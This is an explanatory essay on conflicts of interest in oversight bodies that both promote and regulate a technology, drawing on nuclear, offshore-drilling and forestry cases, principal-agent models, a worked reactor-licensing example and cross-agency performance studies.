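# Conflicts of Interest in Oversight Bodies That Also Pursue the Technology They Regulate

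## What the conflict is and where it occurs

An institutional conflict of interest is a clash between a public body's duty to protect people and another aim that the law gives the body or that the politicians overseeing it reward. The clash can exist even when no official gains personally. It occurs where a state has to restrain a technology that it also wants. Nuclear power has the longest record of this conflict, which also occurs in offshore oil, arms inspection and computer security. Governments that hope to lead in artificial intelligence now run oversight bodies in much the same position.

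The competing aim is usually to promote the technology by funding, developing, buying or exporting it, or by speeding its adoption. A body with a legal duty both to promote a technology and to regulate it has a dual mandate. The standard example is the US Atomic Energy Commission, which had to foster nuclear power and keep it safe until Congress divided the agency in 1974.

The most careful definitions come from medicine, where companies pay for most American biomedical research. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest, such as money or prestige, will unduly influence judgment about a primary one, such as a patient's welfare. By this definition, a conflict exists whether or not anyone yields to it, so pointing one out is not an accusation.

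The committee distinguished conflicts of interest from what it called conflicts of obligation, in which both duties are legitimate and nobody can say beforehand which should take priority. A doctor faces one when keeping a contagious patient's condition confidential may allow someone else to be infected. A dual mandate resembles a conflict of obligation because a legislature imposed both duties, but its classification depends on whether the law ranks them. If the law puts safety first, promotion is a secondary interest and the ordinary definition of a conflict of interest fits. If the law ranks neither first, officials must rank them, often in private and under political pressure to let a plant open. The term institutional conflict of interest covers both situations, because in each one something other than the safety evidence may decide a question about safety.

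### Personal conflicts and regulatory capture

In its guidelines for public servants, the OECD (2003) defines a personal conflict of interest as one in which an official has private interests that could improperly influence official duties. An official who rules on a reactor design while holding shares in the company that sells it has such a conflict. So does an official who negotiates a job with that company before leaving office, a case the OECD singles out.

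The usual remedies for a conflict of interest are to sell the shares or let a colleague decide. But an agency cannot give up its mandate, and if it steps aside, nobody is left to issue the license. Review is also harder because an institution's own leaders must review its conflict, whereas a researcher's conflict can usually go to a superior who gains nothing from it. The Institute of Medicine's *Institutional Conflicts of Interest* (2009) warns that those leaders' reputations and tenure may depend on the income in question. The warning was about universities, hospitals and medical societies, and mostly about money. It applies fairly well to an agency head whose superiors judge performance by reactors built or barrels pumped, though a political stake is harder to measure than a shareholding.

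Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers the agency that regulates it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, apply the term only where regulation consistently or repeatedly shifts away from the public interest and toward the industry's, and where the industry intends and acts to cause that shift, so a rule that benefits an industry is not enough to show capture. They think the closest American case is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, a defunct agency that controlled which airlines could enter the market. At a Senate hearing in 1975, a Justice Department official complained that regulators of this sort had generally used their discretion in favor of the firms they regulated. Carpenter and Moss add that even in this case it is hard to prove that pressure from the airlines was the cause.

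An institutional conflict can exist without capture. A regulator that knows its government wants submarines, cheap electricity, or a lead over a rival may soften the rules just as far as it would under industry pressure, even if no firm has lobbied it. In practice the two mix. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, cite research on the Minerals Management Service, the US regulator of offshore drilling until 2010, which found pressure from special interests, voters, and legislators who had given the agency potentially incompatible aims. The distinction has practical consequences, because a rule against taking industry jobs doesn't address pressure from a legislature that wants more oil.

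Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong when the public would do better to scrap or replace the regulation. The same caution applies to institutional conflicts, because a regulator with a second aim may still prevent many accidents.

### Four positions

The simplest case is the dual mandate, in which one agency promotes and regulates the same industry. Carrigan and Poole (2015) note in *Structuring Regulators* that the US Bureau of Land Management and the Canada-Nova Scotia Offshore Petroleum Board both lease public property to oil and gas companies and then regulate what those companies produce there. Such an agency must be ready to shut down companies that are also its customers.

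The arrangement has serious defenders. Carrigan's *Structured to Fail?* describes a March 2010 congressional hearing on the US Federal Reserve, which sets monetary policy and also supervises banks. Critics feared that it would distort monetary policy to rescue banks whose troubles its supervisors had missed. Two of its former chairs, Ben Bernanke and Paul Volcker, stressed the expertise it had built up, and supporters added that close contact with banks gave it data it needed for monetary policy. Any agency that promotes a technology can make a similar argument, since the people who develop one tend to know how it fails.

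A government department may instead regulate facilities that it runs itself, as the US Department of Energy does at the plants that make nuclear weapons. Under this self-regulation by the state, any order to stop work is one the department gives itself. If an inspector delays production and a manager misses a target as a result, both report, at some level, to the same person.

Separating a regulator from the bodies that promote a technology may shift the conflict of interest to the government above it. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, the main treaty on civil nuclear plants, requires states to keep regulatory functions effectively separate from bodies that promote or use nuclear energy. A regulator can formally meet that requirement and still answer to a government that badly wants the technology. Carrigan and Poole list the usual protections, including fixed terms, boards with several members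 and a bar on dismissal without good cause, but warn that formal independence often does not make an agency independent in practice. Governments still choose who runs the agency, and one funded by annual appropriations remains exposed to pressure from those who vote on its funding.

The number of aims a body has therefore depends on the level of government being considered. Carrigan and Poole observe that the number of missions tends to fall as the view narrows from ministry to agency to division. Japan's nuclear safety agency in 2011 appeared to have one job when considered on its own, but it was part of the ministry in charge of promoting nuclear power. Almost every regulator of a strategic technology belongs to a state that wants both to pursue the technology and to regulate it, so it is more useful to ask how directly the people who want the technology can influence the people who judge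 it.

The remaining position is that of inspectors whose own state gains from what they see. Under reciprocal inspection, each party to a treaty sends its own inspectors to the other's sites under the same rules. Under safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency instead uses its own international staff to check, through accounting, monitoring and inspection, that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. But international inspectors have nationalities too, and the United Nations teams that searched Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s relied on experts on loan from governments.

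An agency that promotes reactors is tempted to overlook problems. An inspector whose government wants military or commercial intelligence is tempted instead to examine more than the treaty requires, or to overstate a doubtful finding. If the inspected state suspects this, it has a reason, or at least an excuse, to refuse access, and the inspection then protects nobody.

### The decisions that can bend

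Few regulators that also pursue a technology would approve something they believed to be dangerous. The conflict is more likely to affect choices where a reasonable person could decide either way. Carpenter and Moss distinguish between weakening regulation when it is formulated, when it is applied and when it is enforced. For a hazardous technology, the conflict arises mostly in five decisions.

- What to test. A hazard that nobody looks for produces no finding, which makes bias here the hardest to detect. An agency can test normal operation thoroughly and leave a rare combination of failures for a later study.
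- What standard to set. Somebody has to choose the acceptable dose, failure rate or margin of error. A standard written after the state has paid for a design may end up fitting that design.
- Whether to license. Outright refusal is the visible form of this decision, but much of it lies in deadlines, exemptions and permission to start now and fix a known problem afterwards.
- What to publish. Accident reports and test results help outsiders to check a regulator, and they also help opponents of the technology. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in widely used software faces a sharper version, since telling the maker lets everybody repair it and keeping quiet lets the agency exploit it. Some governments have an equities process for this, a procedure for weighing disclosure against intelligence use.
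- Whether to punish. A strict rule with no penalties behind it can look the same in the rulebook as one that inspectors enforce.

Most of the conflict occurs outside licensing decisions. Earlier choices about tests and standards may determine whether an application is approved before it reaches a formal vote, and those choices rarely get their own hearing.

### Why military use makes it worse

Moss and Carpenter argue that ordinary American regulation resists capture better than its critics suppose. They credit judicial review, a press that informs the public, and rules that require agencies to announce proposals and take comments. All of these depend on information that secrecy withholds. Secrecy also prevents outside experts from finding mistakes in calculations they have no clearance to read. Some secrecy is necessary, since a published account of how a weapon fails would help an enemy.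 But the officials who decide what must stay secret may be the ones whom publication would embarrass.

Competition with another state makes it harder for a safety regulator to justify delay. In a civil program, a year's delay costs money, and the amount can be roughly estimated. When another state may develop the technology first, supporters of the program can present the same delay as a loss of national security. The estimate of how close the rival has come is secret, and sometimes produced by agencies that want the program to go ahead, so the regulator has no good way to check it. The regulator would still be wrong to ignore it, because the estimate may be sound and a state that falls behind may suffer real harm. But the regulator then has to weigh a large loss it cannot verify against an accident that will probably not happen this year, and the accident tends to be given less weight.

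The state can also be both the customer for a technology and its regulator. If a regulator rejects a commercial product, the applicant bears most of the loss, but if the state ordered the product, paid for its development and is the only buyer, the state bears the loss. The official who would have to explain that loss may outrank the one who found the fault. Self-interest also favors safety to some extent. A navy has strong reason to want reactors that do not injure its crews, but less reason to worry about people who live near the yard where its old reactors end up.

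### What would count as evidence of bias

It is easy to establish from a body's legal duties, budget and chain of command that it has a conflict of interest, but much harder to establish that the conflict caused it to decide something differently.

The National Academies committee explained that rules on conflicts do not require such proof because outsiders can seldom establish motives, many of the people a decision affects cannot judge its quality, and the experts who can may be able to do so only after the damage is done. These are good reasons to correct a bad structure in advance, but not to assume that every decision made under it was bad.

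Carpenter and Moss set a three-part test for capture. Anyone alleging it should give an account of the public interest specific enough to be proved wrong, show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's, and show intentional action by the industry that could plausibly have caused an appreciable part of the shift. The test needs some changes to fit institutional conflicts. The account of the public interest can be a benchmark, such as what the agency's own technical staff advised or how the agency treats a comparable technology that the state has no stake in. Departures from the benchmark should recur and mostly favor the second aim, since honest mistakes should fall on both sides. There should also be some evidence of how the pressure reached the agency, such as a threat to its budget, a dismissed official or a draft that changed after a call from the ministry.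 The test should not require proof of intent, since research cited by the National Academies committee suggests that people can be influenced without being aware of it.

Evidence is stronger when a suspected cause starts and then stops. Carrigan and Poole give the example of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against discrimination at work. The number of lawsuits fell almost at once after President Reagan appointed a pro-industry general counsel in 1981, and rose just as abruptly when that counsel left. This does not show which level of litigation was right, but it makes coincidence an unlikely explanation.

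Much of the supposed evidence is weaker than this. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the act that created the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come to share the railroads' views as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as a sign that the commission was captive. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter records a forecast by a man who may have had an interest in the matter, and is not evidence of what the commission later did. Showing that somebody benefited is also not enough, since nearly any regulation benefits somebody. When a regulator also promotes a technology, every license it grants advances that aim, including licenses that a purely regulatory body would have granted. An investigator must rule out innocent explanations too.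 Moss and Carpenter cite the political scientist Nolan McCarty's argument that in very complex fields a regulator may lean toward industry simply because it needs information that only the industry has.

An accident under a dual mandate does not by itself show that the mandate was to blame, though it may have been. Accidents also happen under regulators with a single mission, as at Three Mile Island in 1979, five years after Congress had separated the regulation of American nuclear power from its promotion. To show that dual mandates cause accidents, one would need to know how often accidents happen with and without them, and committees of inquiry do not study agencies where nothing went wrong. Blaming the mandate for a particular accident would require evidence that a regulator with a single mission would probably have caught the fault.

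The Minerals Management Service sold offshore leases, collected revenue from them and regulated the drilling. The Deepwater Horizon explosion of April 2010 spilled several million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. About a month after the spill began, the agency's parent department had already started to break it up, citing its conflicting missions. Carrigan comments that this and similar reforms show what policymakers believed, or perhaps only that reorganization seemed a workable way to calm people down.

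Carrigan and Poole give reasons to doubt the popular claim that tax collection corrupted safety oversight. The tax and safety staff reported to different associate directors and worked in relative isolation, and reformers before the spill had complained that they cooperated too little. Critics also blamed the fees that the agency kept to offset its budget. Those fees came from leases that were not yet producing, so the agency would have collected more by refusing companies permission to produce. These arguments do not rule out a conflict with the agency's other job, selling leases, which critics also thought incompatible with policing the companies that bought them.

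## How a second mission changes a regulator's decisions

The dispute over the Minerals Management Service shows how easily critics can blame the wrong second mission. Knowing which duties tend to suffer when an agency has several, and why, helps in judging such claims. One influential explanation comes from the economics of employment, and it applies even when officials are not corrupt and the industry does not lobby them.

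### Why effort moves to what superiors can measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when one party, the principal, delegates several tasks to another, the agent. In regulation, the principal is a legislature or a minister, and the agent is a regulatory body or one of its officials. In the paper's opening example, teachers who are paid according to test scores may work harder, but critics of such schemes expect them to spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

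In the model, the agent divides effort among the tasks, and each extra hour is a greater burden than the last. The principal sees only results, not effort, and each result reflects both effort and random error. The principal offers a fixed sum plus a bonus on each measured result. The agent weighs this pay against the burden of the work and divides effort in the way that leaves it best off. A bonus on an error-prone result exposes the agent to bad luck, and because the agent dislikes risk, the principal has to pay extra to make up for it.

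With a single task, the best bonus rate is

α = B′ / (1 + r × C″ × σ²)

Here B′ is the principal's gain from a little more effort, r is the agent's dislike of risk, C″ is the rate at which extra effort becomes more costly, and σ² is the variance of the error. The bonus should be smaller when the measure is noisier.

Adding a second task that nobody can measure changes the top of the fraction to

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

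B₁ and B₂ are the gains from effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is the amount by which work on one raises the cost of further work on the other, and C₂₂ is the equivalent of C″ for the unmeasured task. The denominator also changes, but that does not affect the argument. If the two tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive and the principal should cut the bonus on the measured task, and cut it more when the unmeasured task is more valuable. The best bonus can fall to zero even if the principal measures the first task perfectly.

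Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why home remodeling contracts seldom reward finishing on time, even though delays are common. In their version, the job is worthless unless the builder takes care over details the owner cannot measure. Any bonus for speed then shifts all the builder's attention to speed. A fixed fee works better because the model assumes that the builder will do some work without a bonus and will divide their time as the owner asks when no task pays more than another.

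A minister can easily count the licenses a nuclear agency issues, the months it takes to issue them, and the reactors that open, but the accidents the agency prevents are much harder to count. Suppose a country has 100 reactors, each with a one in 10,000 chance of a serious accident every year. The chance of a decade without a serious accident is about 90 percent. If careless oversight doubled the risk at every reactor, the chance would still be about 82 percent, so the minister could learn very little about the quality of the inspectors' work from ten years without one.

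### Agencies with several goals

Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applies the model to US federal agencies. He predicts that an agency will neglect a goal that is hard to measure if pursuing it interferes with goals that are easier to measure. Neglect is much less of a problem when goals help one another. It can occur even when officials want exactly what the legislature wants, if the legislature cannot be sure of this and so rewards them for results it can see.

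Politicians can reward or punish agencies even though civil servants rarely earn bonuses, but Biber accepts that rewards in government are much cruder than in business. Congress can change an agency's budget or jurisdiction, or summon its head to an unpleasant hearing, and the president can dismiss appointees and block proposals. All of these take up politicians' time, so politicians probably use them only on matters they notice.

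An agency could also avoid the problem by finding better ways to measure the neglected goal. Biber gives several reasons why agencies often fail to do this. Some goals cannot be measured at a reasonable cost. Agencies that pay less than private employers also tend to recruit people by appealing to their sense of mission, and staff who joined to pursue one goal may be slow to develop ways to measure another. The same can happen when most recruits come from one profession.

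His main evidence is the US Forest Service, which at first managed the national forests mostly for timber and water. Laws passed in 1960 and 1976 added or strengthened duties toward wildlife, recreation and scenery. But planning rules still set numerical targets for timber and much vaguer standards for other goals, and managers judged field staff partly by whether they met their timber quotas. Logging in the national forests reached record levels in the 1980s. Biologists had begun warning in the 1970s that logging threatened the spotted owl, which lives in old forests in the Pacific Northwest, but the Service was slow to gather information about the owl.

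This evidence is suggestive, but other causes were at work. Members of Congress and the Reagan administration pressed the Service to cut more timber, and timber sales funded part of its budget. Biber acknowledges this but argues that the foresters' training and the staff's attitudes point to a cause inside the agency as well. The Forest Service is also a single agency that happens to fit the theory, whereas Carrigan compared many.

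A more basic difficulty is that Congress may have been getting what it wanted. If Congress cares mainly about timber, an agency that neglects owls is doing what Congress wants, whatever the statute says. Biber answers that Congress has often been unhappy enough with such results to try to correct them. That answer is weaker for a technology that the state wants for military or economic advantage. The multitask model explains how a legislature that wants both reactors and safety can end up with too little safety, but changing an agency's incentives won't help much if the legislature itself gives safety too little weight.

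### The test that nobody orders

An example with invented numbers shows where a second mission might first affect decisions. A reactor would bring the public a benefit of 100, and an accident would cause harm of 2,000. A regulator with no second mission should license the reactor if the probability of an accident over its life is below 5 percent, because the expected harm (2,000 times that probability) is then less than the benefit.

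A regulator that also promotes reactors may give their benefit more weight. If it multiplies the benefit by w, where w = 1 for an unbiased regulator, it licenses a reactor when the accident probability p is below 100w/2,000. At w = 2, it accepts any reactor with an accident probability below 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for an unbiased regulator. This can happen without anyone at the agency choosing a value for w or being aware of the extra weight.

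Suppose next that the regulator does not know p. Based on experience with similar designs, it estimates a 0.7 chance that p is 2 percent and a 0.3 chance that p is 12 percent. The expected accident loss is 40 for the safer reactor and 240 for the worse one, for a weighted average of 100. The regulator can order a test that costs 5 and reveals which reactor it has.

At any w above 1, a regulator without the test result would license the reactor. The test is therefore useful only if it reveals the worse reactor and changes the decision to a refusal. This happens with probability 0.3, and the regulator then avoids a loss of 240 and gives up a benefit that it values at 100w. The test is worth

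0.3 × (240 − 100w)

to the regulator as long as w is below 2.4. Above 2.4, the regulator would license even the worse reactor, so the result could not change its decision and the test is worth nothing to it.

| Weight on benefits (w) | Accident probability below which it would license | Value of the test to the regulator | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 42 | Tests, and refuses the worse reactor |
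| 2 | 10% | 12 | Tests, and refuses the worse reactor |
| 2.3 | 11.5% | 3 | Licenses without testing |
| 2.5 | 12.5% | 0 | Licenses without testing |

The regulator stops paying for the test when the test's value drops below 5, at about w = 2.23. It would not knowingly license the worse reactor until w passed 2.4. Between these two values, it approves the worse reactor whenever one is proposed, though it would have refused if it had seen the test result. An investigator searching its files would find no license granted despite bad evidence.

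Out of 100 applications, a regulator that tests would license about 70 reactors and should expect 1.4 accidents, while one that does not test would license all 100 and should expect 5. Testing leaves the public better off by an average of 37 per application after subtracting the cost of the test. Licensing every reactor leaves the public no better off than if none had been built.

The size of the gap depends on how much the test costs and what that cost consists of. If the test were free, the regulator would keep testing until w reached 2.4. If the test cost 20, it would stop at about 1.73. If the cost of 5 consists of electricity lost while the test runs, a regulator that overvalues electricity also overvalues the delay, so it stops testing at a lower w, about 2.06, than it would if the same cost did not involve electricity.

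The example also shows that an institutional conflict can exist without doing harm. At w = 2, the regulator counts the benefits of reactors double but still makes the same decisions as an unbiased regulator, because the two possible reactors are so different. If the worse reactor's accident probability were 8 percent instead of 12, the regulator would stop testing at a w of about 1.43 and would knowingly license that reactor above 1.6. If reactors came in every level of risk, some would be just slightly too risky for an unbiased regulator to license, and even a slight bias would lead the regulator to knowingly license a few of them. Bias therefore doesn't always affect testing first, but when it does, someone who reviews only the licensing decisions would miss it.

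The Forest Service's slowness over the spotted owl would fit this pattern. Better figures could have forced it to cut less timber, so as a timber agency it had little reason to pay for them. Biber does not claim that anyone acted in bad faith, and the example does not depend on it. An official with a limited research budget can honestly conclude that a study is unlikely to change anything, and may even be right, given how the agency weighs its goals.

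### The formal case for splitting missions

Giving the two missions to different bodies is the best-known remedy. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a version of it in a model where a principal divides many small tasks between two equally able agents. They find that the agents should never share responsibility for a task, since both would then bear the risk of its measurement error and the principal would have to compensate both. The hardest tasks to measure should go to one agent and the easiest to the other, so that the principal can strongly reward the measurable work without drawing effort away from the rest. The agent with the hard-to-measure tasks gets weaker rewards and puts in less total effort.

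In nuclear power, this means separating a promoter, whose pay and budget depend on reactors built, from a safety regulator, whose budget does not depend on anything so easy to count. Separation alone is not enough, because the original problem returns if the legislature judges the new safety agency by how fast it issues licenses. The US Food and Drug Administration has no duty to sell drugs, but, as Biber points out, the law requires it both to keep unsafe drugs off the market and to review new ones promptly.

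The result rests on strong assumptions. Among the many that Holmstrom and Milgrom list are that the principal can group tasks however it likes, that errors in measuring one task are unrelated to errors in measuring another, and that an hour spent on any task makes an hour on every other more burdensome by the same amount. They warn that a principal has less freedom to divide work than the model assumes, since the person who produces something usually also determines its quality. That warning applies only partly to reactors. Engineers who design a reactor cannot leave safety to someone else, but a separate body can check their work.

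Mathias Dewatripont, Ian Jewitt and Jean Tirole (1999) make a related argument about careers. As Biber summarizes it, an employer finds it hard to judge staff on a vague goal, and staff who leave have trouble showing their next employer how well they pursued it. Both problems give staff less reason to work hard. Performance is easier to judge at an agency with one clear mission, so its staff have more to gain from doing well. The argument assumes that officials care about their reputations with future employers. If those employers are mostly reactor companies, officials may seek a reputation for something other than good regulation.

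Also in 1999, Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argued for separation as a way to limit regulatory capture. A firm has more reason to bribe a regulator that knows everything about it, because that regulator can conceal more. If two regulators each know only part and act independently, each can conceal less, and a corrupt bargain becomes harder to arrange. This argument assumes that the regulators are willing to collude with the firm but not with each other. Separation offers less protection when the pressure comes from a government that both regulators answer to.

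### What a split costs

Moving a regulator's developers to another agency can deprive the regulator of their knowledge of how the technology fails. It may then have to rely on the companies it regulates for that knowledge. The same worry motivated a 1946 argument that international atomic inspectors must also be developers.

*Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) models a regulator that depends on companies in this way. The regulator doesn't know how well a new technology will work. The companies do, but they can't prove what they tell it. Newcomers earn nothing unless the regulator approves the technology, so they would recommend it whatever its effect on the public, and the regulator learns little from them. The established company already profits from the existing market, so its advice is more credible. But it recommends approval only when it expects to win the new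 market itself, which is less likely when more companies compete.

For a regulator concerned mainly with avoiding harm, the probability of approval falls toward zero as the number of companies grows, even though the expected benefit of the technology rises. Callander and Li think this fits the early history of FM radio. In the 1930s RCA, the dominant company, told the Federal Communications Commission that FM would interfere with existing stations and with television. The commission restricted FM, and the public went without the better technology for well over a decade.

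The model covers technologies whose effects are hard to reverse, and the paper's examples include nuclear power and advanced artificial intelligence. It leaves out cases in which companies can supply hard evidence, so a regulator with its own laboratory should do better than it does in the model. Callander and Li also don't compare a separate regulator with a combined one. A combined agency's developers might be no more candid than a company, since they too would want approval for their design.

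Splitting missions between agencies also duplicates work. Lee, in *Beyond Agency Core Mission*, argues that a narrow mission makes an agency easier to run but can raise costs for the government as a whole. Two agencies may each hire specialists in the same subject, and they have to spend time coordinating their decisions. When every agency concentrates on its core mission, there may be problems that no agency is responsible for. Biber adds that some goals cannot sensibly be divided. He thinks it would be silly to put separate agencies in charge of logging, mining and recreation on the same piece of land, because another body would have to settle their disputes and would face the same conflicting goals. Similarly, if an agency that promotes nuclear power disagrees with one that regulates it, a minister or a legislature may have to weigh reactors against safety with less technical knowledge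 than either agency has.

A separate regulator may also undervalue benefits, which in the reactor example means a w below 1. Without a test, such a regulator refuses the reactor, so testing changes its decision only if the reactor proves to be the safer one. The test is therefore worth 0.7 × (100w − 40) to the regulator, which is less than the test's cost of 5 when w is below about 0.47. A regulator with a w between 0.40 and 0.47 would license a reactor it knew was the safer one, but it refuses without testing. Below 0.40, it would refuse even that reactor. With these numbers, refusing every reactor and licensing every reactor each leave the public 37 worse off per application than testing would. But the harm from an accident falls mostly on people near the plant, while the loss from a refusal is spread thinly over everyone who would have used the electricity.

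The best reason not to treat separating regulation from promotion as an end in itself is that a regulator responsible only for safety may neglect a technology's benefits. A legislature can guard against this by telling the regulator to consider benefits, but that gives the regulator a second goal, one that is easier to measure than safety.

### Remedies that leave the agency whole

Biber describes several ways to protect a neglected goal without dividing the agency. One is for the legislature to take back the decision. In 1964 Congress kept the power to create wilderness areas for itself, partly because it doubted that the Forest Service would protect them from logging. It has since had to pass dozens of separate laws to manage them. A legislature could use this approach to decide whether to build a new class of reactor, but it could hardly decide whether each valve is safe.

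A law can also require the agency to study a question it would prefer to skip. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before carrying them out. By 2002 they were producing about 500 full statements and 50,000 shorter assessments a year. In the reactor example, such a law would require the test no matter how the regulator weighed the benefits. But a biased agency can still write the study after it has made up its mind, or hand it to a contractor. Biber finds the evidence on the act's effects ambiguous. The act seems to have worked best where courts, Congress or the public put pressure on the agency. It also seems to have worked partly because agencies had to hire biologists and other specialists to write the studies.

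Another option is to give a second agency a formal right to comment. In 1986 Congress told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licenses hydroelectric dams, to give more weight to the views of wildlife agencies. Biber cites research finding that the commission then attached more environmental conditions to its licenses, especially when wildlife agencies took part. This approach requires few resources, but the deciding agency can still ignore the advice.

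A second agency with power to block decisions is harder to ignore, especially if citizens can go to court when it fails to act. The US Endangered Species Act works this way. Biber credits lawsuits over the spotted owl, under this and other laws, with changing the Forest Service far more than its own new duties had. Logging fell sharply and spending on wildlife research rose. He considers this arrangement the most effective of the remedies, but potentially very expensive. The Port of Oakland, for example, needed permits from several agencies, each with its own narrow goal, to dredge San Francisco Bay for an expansion. After years of studies and lawsuits, the agencies had still not settled whether or how the dredging could go ahead.

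## What comparisons across many agencies found

Comparing many agencies can show whether regulators with a second mission generally do worse. This requires a performance measure that means roughly the same thing in a mine safety office and a farm agency, and few governments have tried to produce one.

Between 2002 and 2008, the US Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget, graded about 1,000 federal programs with a questionnaire called the Program Assessment Rating Tool. The office scored each program on its purpose and design, planning, management and results. Carrigan used only the results score, which ran from 0 to 100 and measured how far the program had met its goals.

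### Regulators with other programs

Carrigan matched 1,062 programs to 144 agencies and gave each agency the average of its programs' scores, weighted by funding. The budget office and the agencies had already labeled the programs by type. He called an agency a multiple-purpose regulator if it had at least one regulatory program and at least one of another type. Employing accountants or personnel staff did not alone put a regulator in this group, because their work supports its regulation.

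| Type of agency | Number of agencies | Average results score |
|---|---|---|
| No regulatory programs | 95 | 56.2 |
| Only regulatory programs | 11 | 63.3 |
| Regulatory and other programs | 38 | 47.9 |

Multiple-purpose regulators scored 9 points lower than the other two groups combined. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 2 percent of the time if the groups did not differ. After Carrigan adjusted for each agency's budget and political leaning, the gap was about 9.5 points, with a margin of error running from about 2 to 17 points. Some multiple-purpose regulators did very well, and the best scored 86.8. The most useful comparison for deciding whether to split a regulator is between multiple-purpose regulators and agencies that only regulate. The agencies that only regulate scored 15 points higher, but there were only 11 of them.

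These agencies' regulatory programs and their other programs scored almost the same, at 49.0 and 48.2. Carrigan takes this as evidence against the popular view that such agencies sacrifice regulation to their other work, because the regulatory programs should then have scored worse. The result also seems to conflict with the multitask model, which predicts that the harder-to-measure task will suffer.

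However, the ratings are a poor test of that prediction. They measured whether a program met goals that agencies had helped set. A regulator could score well if it chose easy safety goals or never ordered a test likely to reveal problems.

Carrigan also tested whether agencies scored lower simply because they did several kinds of work. He repeated the analysis for agencies that combined one type of program, such as grants, loans or research, with another. Five of the six comparisons showed no significant difference. In the sixth, agencies that combined services delivered by federal employees with other programs scored about 11 points lower.

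### Supporting and restraining the same people

Multiple-purpose regulators may perform worse because their staff don't know which mission comes first. Carrigan tested this with federal employee surveys from 2006 and 2008. In multiple-purpose regulators, 29 percent of staff strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals and priorities, compared with 32 percent in the other agencies. Agencies whose staff were surer of this tended to score better. But multiple-purpose regulators still did substantially worse after he adjusted for the survey answers, so this confusion could explain only part of the gap.

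Carrigan (2018) later found, in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, that agencies with more programs performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or companies. Staff in that position were less certain about their agency's priorities. One of his examples is the Social Security Administration, which pays pensions to retired Americans. When it began judging disability claims as well, its staff came into conflict with clients who had previously supported them, and the change nearly tore the agency apart.

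This finding is much closer to the dual mandate than the earlier one. The 2012 comparison counted any regulator that also ran another type of program, even if the two dealt with different people. An agency that promotes reactors and also licenses them has to support and restrain the same companies. Carrigan concludes that reformers should concentrate on conflicts of this kind and leave other combinations alone. He also warns that the usual remedies have drawbacks, since ranking the missions can lead an agency to neglect the lower-ranked one, and separating them inside the agency can damage coordination.

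### How far to trust the ratings

The budget office was part of a Republican White House, and agencies with a conservative reputation scored higher. An agency about as conservative as the Department of the Interior had an expected score roughly 11 points higher than one about as liberal as the Department of Labor, a difference slightly larger than the effect of combining missions. Carrigan adjusted for political leaning, but he had to rely on experts' opinions of whole departments, which may hide differences between the agencies inside them.

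The evidence behind the scores was also often thin. Heinrich (2012) examined what 95 health programs submitted to the budget office. Where programs offered evidence, most of it was internal and qualitative, and about half did not compare their performance with that of similar programs. Carrigan replies that random errors would make a real gap harder to detect but would not create one. That is right if the errors were unrelated to whether an agency had several missions.

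No part of the rating directly measured how willing an agency was to refuse a license or how many accidents it prevented. A 9-point drop therefore does not show that a blowout or a meltdown is more likely, and Carrigan does not claim that it does.

Keckler's *Independent Agencies and Research Program Performance* (2022) used the same ratings to examine protection from political control. It compared programs in ordinary departments with programs in independent agencies, which usually have several leaders whom the president cannot dismiss over a policy disagreement. The budget office gave its top grade, "effective," to 49 percent of the 75 programs run by independent commissions and to 17 percent of the 941 programs run by other agencies. After controlling for program type, Keckler still found that greater independence was associated with higher ratings.

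The advantage of commissions in the ratings appeared to come mainly from certain types of program, notably research, so it offers only weak support for insulating safety regulators from a government that wants their technology. A commission of people with different views may be good at choosing research projects without being any better at regulating a reactor. The ratings also came from an office that worked for the president, so they could not show whether independent regulators were better at resisting him.

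### The case for keeping roles together

These agencies did not receive their missions at random. Politicians may combine tasks because the work is closely connected, and such work may be difficult whoever does it. Multiple-purpose regulators could then score badly because their work is difficult, and splitting them might not help.

Carrigan considered the opposite possibility, that politicians break up agencies because they perform badly. He argued that this would make the gap look smaller than it is, because the worst combined agencies would drop out of the sample. His answer is reasonable, but it does not account for the difficulty of the agencies' work. Following agencies before and after a split would be a better test, but the ratings did not allow it because the budget office reassessed only some programs each year.

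Carrigan studied the Minerals Management Service to find out when combining roles might be worthwhile. He argues that missions with conflicting goals can still involve tasks that require close coordination. For example, officials who decide which parts of the seabed to lease presumably need much of the same geological knowledge as those who judge whether drilling there is safe. Separating the two groups reduces confusion about goals but makes it harder for them to share what they know. In *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), he used a formal model to show that one agency with competing missions can be better than two when the tasks need enough coordination.

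The offshore regulator was itself created to fix a problem of competing missions. According to a review of Carrigan's book for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, Interior Secretary James Watt created it in 1982, mainly because the US Geological Survey had failed to balance collecting royalties with its scientific work. Politicians and government auditors welcomed the change. After the 2010 spill, the government tried again to fix the problem by breaking up the regulator, and by October 2011 revenue, leasing and safety were in separate offices.

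In Policy Perspectives' *Q&A with Dr. Christopher Carrigan on Regulation* (2018), Carrigan describes a cycle in which politicians break up an agency after a disaster, put it back together about 20 years later when something else goes wrong, and then break it up again. Each reorganization is expensive and replaces one set of problems with another. He concludes that officials should expect any structure to have weaknesses and plan for them, not that structure is unimportant.

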